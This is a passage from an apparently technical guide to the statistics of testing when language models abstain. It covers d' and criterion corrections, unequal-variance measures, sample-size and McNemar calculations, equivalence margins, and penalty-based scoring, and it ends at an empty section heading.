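The formula for d' fails if a model always or never abstains on one kind of item, because z(100%) and z(0%) are infinite. Dong and colleagues and *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* both use the log-linear correction, which adds half a response to each count:

H = (hits + 0.5) ÷ (insufficient items + 1)

F = (false alarms + 0.5) ÷ (sufficient items + 1)

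This changes d' only slightly for Models A and B, from 0.44 to 0.43 and from 1.28 to 1.26. A perfect model's d', however, depends on the size of the test. It is 5.16 with 100 items of each kind and 3.96 with 20, so d' shouldn't be used to rank models that have perfect scores on tests of different sizes.

The correction can also make a model appear to discriminate slightly when it doesn't. If a test has 100 insufficient items but only 50 sufficient ones, a model that always abstains gets a d' of about 0.25 instead of 0. Using equal numbers of each kind avoids this, and matched pairs provide equal numbers automatically.

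### Curves of different widths

The standard formula for d' assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) compared the probabilities that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters assigned to their right and wrong answers to factual questions. The right answers had the wider curve in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and sampling temperature.

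This is a different judgement from recognising insufficient evidence, and larger models may behave differently. But an abstention test could plausibly show the same pattern, because some gaps in the evidence are obvious and others are subtle, which would spread out the curve for cases with insufficient evidence.

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) explains how to detect and allow for unequal widths. A tester plots z(H) against z(F) for several thresholds of one model. The points should lie on a straight line whose slope, s, is the ratio of the two widths, here sufficient to insufficient. A measure called d_a then replaces d':

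d_a = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

When the slope s is 1, d_a equals d'. Cacioli's slopes for models trained to follow instructions were mostly between 0.5 and 0.65. With a slope of 0.6, d_a in the passage test would be 0.82 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.83 for Qwen3-32B. The larger model's clear lead in d' would disappear, and the tie in their shifts would be a better guide than d'. Nobody has published the slopes for that test, so either reading could be right.

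Unequal widths can also make a change in readiness to abstain look like a change in discrimination. Suppose s is 0.6 and a model abstains on 82% of insufficient items and 31% of sufficient ones. If only its threshold for abstaining rises, the rates might fall to 50% and 2%. Its d' would rise from 1.4 to 2.0, although the curves haven't moved.

A tester can't estimate the slope from one pair of rates, but can get more pairs by asking the model to rate how likely it is that the evidence is insufficient, for example from 0 to 100, and treating each rating as a possible threshold. The same ratings give an AUROC, which doesn't depend on the model's actual threshold or on the shape of the curves.

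### The mix of items

The values of d' and c depend on which items the test contains. The number of items of each kind doesn't directly affect them, because each rate is a proportion of the items of its own kind.

A model whose threshold is 1 standard deviation above the centre of the sufficient curve has a false-alarm rate of 16%. If a test has subtle gaps and its insufficient curve is centred at 1, the model abstains on 50% of the insufficient items and has a c of +0.5. If the gaps are obvious and the curve is centred at 3, the model abstains on 98% of them and has a c of −0.5. The first tester would call the model reluctant to abstain and the second would call it too ready, though it used the same threshold on both tests.

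Dong and colleagues compared FLIPACT with four other tests of whether models know when to act, using 18 models. Models with better discrimination on FLIPACT also tended to have a higher d' on three of the four tests, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.70. The criterion, c, was much less consistent across tests. Its correlation with FLIPACT was near zero for two tests, weak for a third, and 0.51 for the fourth, although that last result depended on three models. A tester can therefore use c to compare models on the same items, but shouldn't describe a model as generally reluctant based on one test.

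### When d' moves although only caution should

If d' and c measure separate things, changing a model's readiness to give one answer should change c but not d'. Laubrock tested this in *Represented but misread* (2026) with six open-weight models and further-trained versions of them. The models judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Laubrock told them in some prompts that 20% of the texts were AI-generated and in others that 80% were. This should make the models more or less ready to answer "AI" without making the texts easier to tell apart.

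When the stated share rose, c moved reliably towards "AI" in 42 of 72 comparisons. The average change over all 72 was 1.19. Sensitivity (d') changed slightly, by 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction, and the interval for the change excluded zero in 28 comparisons. Swapping the order of the two answers had a large effect on c (0.78) and a small one on d' (0.16).

In 24 comparisons c didn't change, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the prompt. Laubrock could still estimate d' from the probabilities of the two answers, using the formula d' = √2 × z(AUROC). Similarly, a model that always abstains in its final reply may still assign usably different probabilities to abstaining when the evidence is sufficient and when it isn't. That difference is evidence about what further training might bring out, but it doesn't benefit a user who sees only the replies.

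Some of Laubrock's d' values were negative, as low as −1.30, so those models gave "AI" a higher probability for human texts than for AI texts. General caution can't produce this, since it shifts the probability in the same direction for both kinds of text. In an abstention test, a clearly negative d' would mean that the model abstains more when the evidence is sufficient than when it is insufficient. The first thing to check would be whether the labels are reversed.

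Cacioli found a larger departure from the theory. He had expected temperature to change only the criterion, but raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 also increased the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.15. Accuracy fell, in one case from 59% to 34%, so the higher AUROC didn't reflect greater knowledge. The higher temperature had changed the answers themselves and spread out their probabilities. A prompt that encouraged caution hardly changed the criterion, c, but lowered the discrimination measure, d_a, by 0.11 to 0.25.

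These findings support using d' and c as approximate measures, as long as small differences are given little weight. A gap of 0.15 in d' between two prompts could be the kind of drift Laubrock observed. The range of 1.07 across *AgentAbstain*'s models is far too large to be explained by such drift, but the 0.05 gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 is too small to show that the two models differ.

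Testers who use several prompts should calculate d' for each one before averaging, as *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* does. Suppose a model's hit and false-alarm rates are 90% and 50% with one prompt, and 50% and 10% with another. Its d' is 1.28 with each prompt. Pooling the responses first gives rates of 70% and 30%, which lowers d' to 1.05.

### Which measures to report together

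For each model and prompt, a results table should contain:

- the number of items of each kind, the hits and the false alarms, so that readers can calculate any other measure
- the shift, which needs no assumption about curves
- d' and c, with the correction used and a note of which response counts as a hit
- paired accuracy, beside the model's accuracy when it has to answer the sufficient versions.

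The last item matters because d' treats all definite answers the same, whether they are right or wrong. A model could abstain on exactly the right items, answer all the others wrongly and still have a perfect d'. Its paired accuracy would be 0%, and the forced-answer control would show that the model had trouble with the task itself, not with deciding when to abstain.

Precision is useful to someone who has to act on each abstention, for example by sending the question to a colleague, but only if it is calculated for the share of questions with insufficient evidence expected in actual use. F1 is best left out, but if a benchmark requires it, the next row should show the F1 score for always abstaining.

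When the shift and d' rank two models differently, the tester should publish both and collect graded ratings before declaring a winner.

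## How many questions the test needs

Every measure in a results table is an estimate, and another set of questions would give a different one. Suppose a model abstains on 12 of 20 notices with insufficient evidence and on 8 of 20 with sufficient evidence. The shift is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −10 to +50. The model may distinguish the two cases very well, or it may abstain slightly more often when the evidence is sufficient.

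The interval depends on the standard error, which measures how much an estimate varies from one sample of questions to the next. For two separate sets of 20 questions it is

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 20 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 20) = 0.155

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 30 points.

### What ten questions can show

A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that a model rarely over-claims. A model that over-claims on 31% of questions still has about a 1-in-40 chance of making no errors on ten questions, so after a perfect score on ten, the exact 95% confidence interval for the over-claiming rate is 0% to 31%.

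*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* used ten questions for each of five kinds of evidence. It compared an instruction to abstain with a gate, a program that blocks answers if they vary between attempts or have little support in the supplied text. On the ten questions with sufficient evidence, the gate scored 100% and the instruction 90% for all three models, which the paper counts as an advantage for the gate. But the difference is one question per model, and an error rate of one in ten has an exact confidence interval from 0.3% to 45%. If the two methods were equally good, all three differences would still point the same way a quarter of the time, even assuming that the models didn't all fail on the same question.

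Ten questions were still enough to show a very large effect. Without the instruction, GPT-4o-mini gave a definite answer to all ten questions with conflicting evidence, and with the instruction it answered none of them. If the instruction had no effect, all ten answers would change in the same direction in only about 2 studies in 1,000. The author, Hintsanen, presents the work as a demonstration of a mechanism and acknowledges that it needs larger samples.

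After no errors in ten questions, the usual formula for a confidence interval gives a standard error of zero and an interval with no width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of models whose true accuracy they had set. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual formula for large samples. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often. Intervals from bootstrapping (resampling the test's own results many times) were also too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which standard software can calculate, or a Bayesian one. After no errors in ten questions, the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate runs from 0% to 28%.

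### Discordant pairs and McNemar's test

A tester can calculate how many questions a test needs before running it. The power of a test is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. By convention, testers aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect, in either direction, when there is none.

Take a model that abstains on 50% of questions with sufficient evidence and 60% of those with insufficient evidence. If the two sets of questions are unrelated, the number needed in each is

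n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two abstention rates. This gives about 385 questions of each kind, or 770 in all.

Matched pairs usually need fewer. Suppose a tester runs 100 pairs and gets these results:

| | Abstains on insufficient version | Answers insufficient version |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains on sufficient version | 35 | 5 |
| Answers sufficient version | 15 | 45 |

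The model abstained on 50 of the 100 insufficient versions and 40 of the 100 sufficient ones, a shift of 10 percentage points. In 80 pairs it did the same thing with both versions, so those pairs can't show which version makes it abstain more. McNemar's test uses only the other 20, called discordant pairs. The model abstained only on the insufficient version in 15 of these and only on the sufficient version in 5. If the evidence made no difference, either result would be equally likely in each discordant pair, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The shift is therefore statistically significant at the 5% level. Treating the versions as two unrelated sets of 100 questions would give a p-value of about 15% from the same responses.

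The number of pairs needed depends on the shift, s, and the share of pairs that are discordant, D:

n = [1.96√D + 0.84√(D − s²)]² ÷ s²

To detect a 10-point shift, the test needs about 155 pairs if 20% of them are discordant and 233 if 30% are. To detect a 5-point shift with 20% discordant, it needs 626, so halving the shift roughly quadruples the number of pairs. With only 100 pairs, the test would detect a true 10-point shift with 20% discordant about 60% of the time, so the tester in the example could have missed a real shift of that size.

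Pairing saves questions only if the model tends to respond alike to both versions. If its responses to the two versions were unrelated, about half the pairs in this example would be discordant, and the tester would need about 390 pairs, which is no improvement on unrelated questions. A smaller effect can also be stronger evidence than a larger one if fewer pairs are discordant. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), which compares ways of helping models answer questions about videos, a 3.0-point effect with few discordant pairs was more informative than a 3.5-point effect with many.

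Testers rarely know D in advance. They can estimate it from a pilot or from earlier results, or borrow a method from clinical trials. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) describes a design in which researchers count the discordant pairs partway through and adjust the sample size, without looking at which way those pairs went. An abstention test can do the same, as long as the tester doesn't change the shift the test is meant to detect.

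In *Qistas*, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) planned a fairness test that checks whether models refuse a request more often when it concerns one social group than another. They calculated that a test with 30 pairs of requests could detect only an extreme imbalance, so they raised the number to 50. Even then, if the model refuses only one of the two requests in 30% of the pairs, at least 84% of those refusals must concern the same group for the test to have 80% power. That corresponds to a difference of about 20 percentage points in refusal rates, so an abstention test with 50 pairs would have a similar limit.

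Many online calculators give the number of questions needed for each of two unrelated sets. A tester can easily make the mistake of adjusting that number for pairing by multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the paired results. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) shows that, with three common tools, this gives about half the correct number. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, it gives 515 questions instead of 1,028.

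### What ArcticAbstain could detect

The same reasoning can show how small a shift a finished test could detect. Wilcox and colleagues used 194 questions, each in two versions, one with the right answer among the options and one without it. They published a 95% interval for each model's shift. Dividing the width of an interval by 3.92 gives the standard error, and multiplying that by 2.8 gives the smallest shift the test would detect 80% of the time.

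| Model | Shift (points) | 95% interval | Smallest reliably detectable shift (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | +11.1 | 5.7 to 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +10.8 | 5.7 to 16.1 | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +6.2 | 0.9 to 11.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +3.9 | 0.6 to 7.4 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +2.6 | −0.1 to 5.4 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +2.5 | −1.7 to 6.9 | 6.1 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | +1.9 | 0.3 to 4.0 | 2.6 |
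| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | +1.5 | 0.3 to 3.3 | 2.1 |

For the four models that abstained most, the detection limit was 6 to 8 points. At its strictest, the correction for testing eight models raises this to 8 to 10 points. If Opus 5's true shift is 6.2 points, it would be significant in about 62% of tests of this size without the correction and about a third with it. The non-significant results for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 therefore don't show that these models abstain indiscriminately. Detecting a 5-point shift in a model whose responses vary as much as Opus 5's would take about 450 questions.

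The figures for Sol and Terra are less reliable because these models hardly ever abstained. Terra never abstained when the right answer was present, so all its changes were in the same direction. Its uncorrected p-value of 0.065 is close to the 0.0625 (2 chances in 32) that the test gives when only five questions change. A two-sided test needs at least six changed questions to reach the 5% level. Yet Terra's bootstrap interval excludes zero, which fits the finding by Bowyer and colleagues that such intervals are too narrow when there is little data.

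### Supporting a claim of no discrimination

A non-significant shift may mean that the model doesn't discriminate or that the test was too small. Similarly, Kotawala points out that a gap too small for a benchmark to detect isn't evidence that two models are equal. Alseelawi and Aljumaily commit to publishing every finding of "no evidence of an effect" with the smallest effect the test could have detected.

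Supporting a claim of "no discrimination" requires an equivalence test. Before collecting data, the tester sets a margin, which is the largest shift that is too small to matter. The claim is supported if the whole 90% interval for the shift lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% risk of error. One tests whether the shift is below the upper margin, and the other tests whether it is above the lower margin.

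Sonnet 5's 90% interval on ArcticAbstain runs from about −1 to +6 points. The model would pass with a margin of 10 points and fail with a margin of 5, so a tester who chose the margin after seeing the data could reach either conclusion. The margin should also be small compared with the shift that a perceptive model could show. On ArcticAbstain, lack of knowledge limited Sol's possible shift to perhaps 43 points, so a 10-point shift would be nearly a quarter of the maximum, which is too large to call negligible.

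If the true shift is zero, the number of pairs needed for 80% power is

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × D ÷ margin²

If 20% of pairs are discordant, the test needs about 171 pairs for a margin of 10 points and 685 for a margin of 5. A true shift of 2 points doubles the number needed for the 5-point margin, to about 1,370.

The shift in abstention rate can also be too small to matter even when the model discriminates meaningfully between questions with and without a right answer. Sol's interval for the shift runs from 0.3 to 4 points, which is inside a 5-point margin. But Sol abstained on 2.1% of the questions without a right answer and 0.2% of those with one, which gives a d' of about 0.8. That estimate is very uncertain because it depends on about a dozen abstentions. When both rates are near 0% or 100%, the tester should set the margin on d' or on the AUROC of graded ratings rather than on the shift.

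### Repeated runs and related questions

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) divides the uncertainty of a score into a part that comes from the model's variation between runs and a part that comes from the choice of questions. Running each question ten times reduces only the first part, because it adds responses but no new questions.

In one of Miller's examples, two models answer 198 questions. With one run each, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is 13.2 points, and with ten runs it is 7.5. By the same formula, unlimited runs would lower it only to about 6.6, so detecting a smaller difference requires more questions. The same formula applies when one model answers two versions of each question.

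Close agreement between runs can make a result look more certain than it is. GPT-5.5's three runs of *AgentAbstain* differed by only 2.5 points in paired accuracy, but resampling the tasks gives an interval from 46.8% to 58.4%, more than four times as wide.

Lowering the temperature to make runs more alike isn't a good solution either. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of choosing the right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always picks its more likely answer, so each question scores either 0 or 1. The variation between runs disappears, but the variation between questions triples.

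Paraphrases have much the same problem as repeated runs. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used school mathematics problems made from templates by changing details such as names and numbers. When the 100 problems in a test came from 100 different templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between samples. When they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each, it was 9.2 points. Survey researchers describe this loss of precision with the design effect:

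design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions from each source and ρ is the correlation between results from the same source. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, so with 10 variants per source the design effect is about 7.7, and the 100 problems give only about as much information as 13 unrelated ones.

Questions from other sources are less similar to each other. In Qiu's second example, coding tasks from the same software project had a typical correlation of only about 0.03. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

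In a matched test, the correlation that matters for sample size is between the pairs' changes in abstention, not their abstention rates. A model may abstain more on every question about a confusing notice, but this cancels within each pair. If removing a fact has a similar effect on every question about the same notice, the test needs more pairs. Alseelawi and Aljumaily assume a correlation of 0.3 for a part of their test with two pairs per template, which multiplies the number of pairs needed by a design effect of 1.3. Under the same assumption, an abstention test that needed 155 unrelated pairs would need about 202.

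Bootstrapping can take all this into account if the tester resamples whole questions:

1. Draw questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original.
2. For each question drawn, keep both versions and every run together.
3. Calculate the shift, d' and c from this new sample.
4. Repeat thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

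Wilcox and colleagues did this for the shift with 10,000 samples. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) does the same for 304 database-style queries that each appear under many conditions, and warns that resampling individual responses would understate the uncertainty. If several questions share a notice, the tester should resample whole notices instead of individual questions.

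This method works poorly with few sources. When Qiu resampled whole templates in tests with only 10 of them, the 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. With two software projects, they contained it 53% of the time, and with one they never did, because a single source can't show how sources differ. A hundred questions about five notices are therefore a poor basis for an interval, whichever formula the tester uses.

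### Testing several models

The Holm correction reduces the risk of false positives when there are several tests. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With eight models, the smallest must be below 0.05 ÷ 8, the next below 0.05 ÷ 7, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

On ArcticAbstain, Fable 5.1 and Astra passed easily. Opus 5 came third with a p-value of 0.031, which was above the threshold of 0.0083 (0.05 ÷ 6) at that step. The procedure stopped there, so Gemini 3.8 Flash (0.037) and Sol (0.049) also failed.

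The correction requires a larger test. A test with 20% discordant pairs needs about 253 pairs instead of 155 to detect a 10-point shift at the strictest step for eight models. Kotawala calculates that 40 comparisons require up to 2.11 times as many questions. Testers should decide in advance which comparisons the correction covers, including those for any extra prompts or types of evidence gap they intend to test separately. Alseelawi and Aljumaily limit the number of comparisons by testing only pooled results and reporting each subject area without a significance test.

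### Comparing two models' discrimination

Fable 5.1's shift on ArcticAbstain was significant after correction and Opus 5's was not, but showing that Fable discriminates better requires a separate test of the difference between their shifts. That difference is 4.6 points. If the sampling errors of the two shifts are independent, its 95% interval runs from about −3 to +12 points, so Opus could be as good as Fable or slightly better.

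Comparing two shifts takes more questions than detecting one because both shifts have measurement error. If those errors are independent and equally large, the comparison needs twice as many questions. The difference between two models' shifts is also often smaller than either shift, and halving the effect increases the number of questions by a further factor of four. If Fable's true lead is 4.6 points, a test would need about 1,040 questions to detect it reliably.

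The tester needs the independent-errors calculation only when the responses to each question are unavailable. With those responses, the tester can subtract one model's change from the other's on every question and test whether the average difference is zero. If the two models tend to detect missing evidence on the same questions, some of the error cancels and the test needs fewer questions. Alseelawi and Aljumaily plan a test of this kind to find out whether using Iraqi dialect widens the gap in refusals between social groups.

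For d' and c, the tester can calculate both models' values in each bootstrap sample and take the difference. *AgentAbstain* compared the criteria (c) of DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro this way. V4 Pro's criterion was higher by 0.27, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.41, so its greater reluctance to abstain is unlikely to be due to which tasks happened to be in the test.

The top two models in *AgentAbstain*, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, had paired accuracies of 59.4% and 59.1%. On the 251 pairs where both had usable results, Gemini succeeded on 35 that Opus failed, and Opus succeeded on 36 that Gemini failed. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1.00 because these 71 pairs are split as evenly as possible.

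The models may still differ. The interval for the gap runs from 7.2 points in Opus's favour to 5.5 points in Gemini's. At this rate of disagreement between the models, detecting a 5-point gap reliably would take about 890 pairs.

Gemini and Opus are tied only in paired accuracy. Their criteria clearly differ, at 0.56 for Gemini (interval 0.43 to 0.71) and 0.01 for Opus (−0.11 to 0.13). Gemini's d' is higher, 2.06 against 1.73. The intervals for d' overlap, but two estimates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap a little. Treating the two as independent gives a difference of 0.33 with an interval from −0.04 to 0.70, which includes zero, so the test narrowly fails to show that Gemini discriminates better. About 670 pairs would be enough to detect a difference of that size reliably.

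Even very large tests may not separate models with similar scores. Kotawala examined the top ten models on a public leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with 12,032 questions. For four of the nine pairs of adjacent models, the benchmark was too small to reliably detect a gap of the observed size. Allowing for similarities between questions on the same subject raised this to six pairs. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, the adjustment raised the number of questions needed from 432 to 13,621, because the gap between them came mostly from particular subjects.

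### Planning a test

The table assumes 80% power, a 5% two-sided error rate (5% on each side for equivalence) and unrelated questions. McNemar's exact test needs somewhat more pairs than the formula gives. If several questions share a source, the tester should multiply the number by the design effect. A forced-answer control also adds to the total, because the tester will discard or separate the questions that the model can't answer. For example, if a model can answer only 70% of the questions, the tester needs about 220 pairs to get 155 usable ones.

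| Aim | Assumption | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Show an over-claiming rate below 5% | The model makes no errors | 72 insufficient questions |
| Detect a 10-point shift with unrelated questions | Rates of 50% and 60% | 385 of each kind |
| Detect a 20-point shift with matched pairs | 30% discordant | 57 pairs |
| Detect a 10-point shift with matched pairs | 20% discordant | 155 pairs |
| Detect a 10-point shift with matched pairs | 30% discordant | 233 pairs |
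| Detect a 10-point shift in each of eight models | 20% discordant, strictest Holm step | 253 pairs |
| Detect a 5-point shift with matched pairs | 20% discordant | 626 pairs |
| Show that a shift is within 10 points of zero | 20% discordant, true shift zero | 171 pairs |
| Show that a shift is within 5 points of zero | 20% discordant, true shift zero | 685 pairs |
| Detect a 10-point difference between two models' shifts | 20% discordant for each model, independent errors | 314 pairs |
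| Detect a 5-point difference between two models' shifts | 20% discordant for each model, independent errors | 1,256 pairs |

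## Changing the penalty for errors to see whether abstention follows confidence

A matched test changes the evidence and keeps the scoring rule the same. A tester can also ask the same questions under several penalties for wrong answers. If a model can estimate how likely its answers are to be right and acts on those estimates, it should abstain more as the penalty rises.

### The confidence at which answering pays

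Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs k points. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score from giving it is

p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than k ÷ (1 + k).

| Penalty for an error (k) | Answer only if confidence exceeds | Expected score from answering at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.8 |
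| 1 | 0.5 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 |

A model that is 80% confident should therefore answer at the first three penalties and abstain at the last.

The same rule can take the form of a reward for abstaining. If a correct answer scores 1, an error scores 0 and abstaining scores 0.75, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above 75%, the same threshold as with a penalty of 3.

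### Running the test and plotting the results

The questions should range from easy to hard, because a model that is sure of every answer has no reason to respond to the penalty. The test then has four steps:

1. Run a forced-answer control and record the model's confidence in each answer.
2. Ask every question again at each penalty, in a new session, changing only the number in the prompt.
3. Check that the abstention rate rises with the penalty.
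4. Check individual questions. Apart from random variation, a model that abstains at a penalty of 3 shouldn't answer the same question at a penalty of 9.

The tester can plot the results on one graph, with the share of questions answered (called coverage) on the horizontal axis and the share of those answers that are wrong on the vertical axis. The tester draws a curve by adding the model's forced answers one at a time, from most to least confident. If confidence ranks the answers well, the curve stays low until coverage is high, then rises. The tester then plots the model's own decisions at each penalty as separate points, which show how many questions it chose to answer and how well it chose them.

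Two invented models show why the curve and the points are both necessary. Each answers 65 of 100 questions correctly when forced to answer. Model C is right on 57 of 60 easy questions and 8 of 40 hard ones, and it reports 99% confidence on the easy ones and 92% on the hard ones. Model D reports 65% confidence on every question and is equally likely to be right on each one. The table gives each model's total score if it applies the rule to its reported confidence.

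| Penalty | Model C | Model C if it answered only the easy questions | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +30 | +54 | +30 |
| 3 | −40 | +48 | 0 |
| 9 | −250 | +30 | 0 |

Model C's confidence ranks its answers well, but the model is so overconfident that it answers every question at every penalty and gets 35% wrong. Its curve shows that answering only the 60% of questions it is most confident about would reduce the error rate to 5%. Adjusting its confidence to match its accuracy would fix the problem. Model D is perfectly calibrated and abstains exactly when it should, but its curve is flat at 35% errors. Changing its threshold wouldn't help because its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

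### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks set the penalty for errors at zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) examined ten evaluations used by popular leaderboards. Only one, WildBench, gave any real credit for "I don't know", and even there a fair answer containing factual errors could score higher. Developers choose models and training methods partly by such scores. Kalai and colleagues argue that this helps over-claiming survive, building on an argument OpenAI first published in 2025.

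They propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. They tested this on SimpleQA's 4,326 factual questions with a simple error-reduction method, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. With no rule in the prompt, the method cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, which would have looked like a step backwards on an accuracy leaderboard. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1 for each error, the method raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55. When the researchers applied the same penalty without telling the model, the method still raised the score, from 0.43 to 0.52. Most of the reversal therefore came from penalising errors rather than from telling the model about the penalty.

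Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the stated penalty for errors rose from 0 to 1, 3 and 9. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so they would have done better by always abstaining. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's definite answers were right. We can't tell from the score alone whether the model was overconfident or had a good estimate of its chances but failed to apply the threshold.

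A smaller comparison shows how much a stated rule can matter. With no rule in the prompt, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right. When the prompt told it never to abstain, it abstained on 1.5% and got 21.8% right. It answered about 62 more questions in every 100 but got only about 6 more right. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on about 9% of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 43% of those it had answered, so its abstentions were far from arbitrary.

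### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, the benchmark behind the index for people choosing between models, uses a penalty of 1. The original version, described by Jackson and colleagues, asks 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics without documents or tools. The prompt tells the model that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. Under this scoring, answering is worthwhile at any confidence above 50%, but a cautious model could reasonably read the instruction as asking for much more.

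Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that drops the questions that had become too easy, reports three main measures. The table shows the leading models in early November 2026 and the scores a model would get if it always abstained.

| Measure | Formula | Leader | Always abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net Score | 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | 0 |
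| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | 0% |
| Hallucination Rate (lower is better) | wrong ÷ all questions not answered correctly | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | 0% |

The Hallucination Rate measures how often a model answers wrongly, rather than abstaining, when it fails to give a correct answer. Because the rate ignores right answers, a model that answered every question and got 99% right would have a Hallucination Rate of 100%. A model that always abstained would have a perfect rate of 0%. The rate therefore needs to be reported with accuracy.

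The Hallucination Rate also counts toward Artificial Analysis' general Intelligence Index. According to Raschka, who maintains an online gallery of model scores, accuracy on this benchmark makes up 10% of the index and avoiding hallucination makes up 5%. If both enter as plain percentages, a model that never answered would get 5 of those 15 points, and Fable 5.1 would get about 8.4.

The penalty affects which model leads. The published figures imply that Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and 22% wrongly, while Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Fable leads if the penalty for an error is less than about half a point, and Carbon leads if it is higher. With a penalty of 9, the same answers would give Carbon about +17 and Fable about −130. Either model might abstain differently if the prompt stated that penalty, which AA-Omniscience doesn't test.

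### Changing a model's confidence from inside

Confidence and abstention could be linked because something else, such as the question's topic, affects both. Kumaran and colleagues tried to rule this out with a four-phase study. The first two phases, the forced run and the run with an abstention option, showed that GPT-4o's confidence predicted its abstentions. In the third they altered confidence directly, and in the fourth they told models what threshold to use.

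The third phase used activation steering, which adds a pattern to a model's internal activity while it processes a question. The researchers recorded the activity of Gemma 3 27B on 50 questions it had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. They averaged the activity for each group and subtracted the low-confidence average from the high-confidence one to get a "high confidence" pattern, then reversed it to get a "low confidence" pattern. They added these patterns at varying strengths as the model answered 500 other questions.

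Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability between the answers and the abstention option, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

The intervention clearly caused the change in abstention, but it may not have changed confidence alone. The researchers defined high and low confidence by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the abstention option, so the pattern may also contain a readiness to choose that option. The 67% figure has a similar weakness, because the measure of shifted probability includes the probability of abstaining, which is very close to the outcome the measure is meant to explain.

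Gemma's abstentions also did little to avoid errors. When steering made it answer only about a third of the questions, 59.2% of its answers were right, compared with 53.7% when steering made it answer 93%. The difference would have been far larger if Gemma had mainly declined the questions it was going to get wrong. Abstention can follow a model's confidence closely even when that confidence poorly predicts whether the answer is right.

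In the fourth phase, the prompt told the model to estimate its confidence silently and abstain if it was below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was much too cautious. Leaving aside a small adjustment for difficulty, the threshold at which it abstained half the time was roughly

1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in percent. If it had followed the instruction exactly, that threshold would have equalled its confidence. Instead, at 80% confidence it already abstained half the time when the threshold was only 46%. Even at 100% confidence, the formula gives a threshold of 82%. The multiplier was close to 1 for DeepSeek's model (1.05), higher for Qwen's (1.49) and lower for Gemma (0.66).

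With the prompt wording used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the effect of the threshold wasn't statistically significant. The researchers then generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's result therefore shows that it can respond to a threshold, but not that it usually does.

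### Models that hardly respond to the penalty

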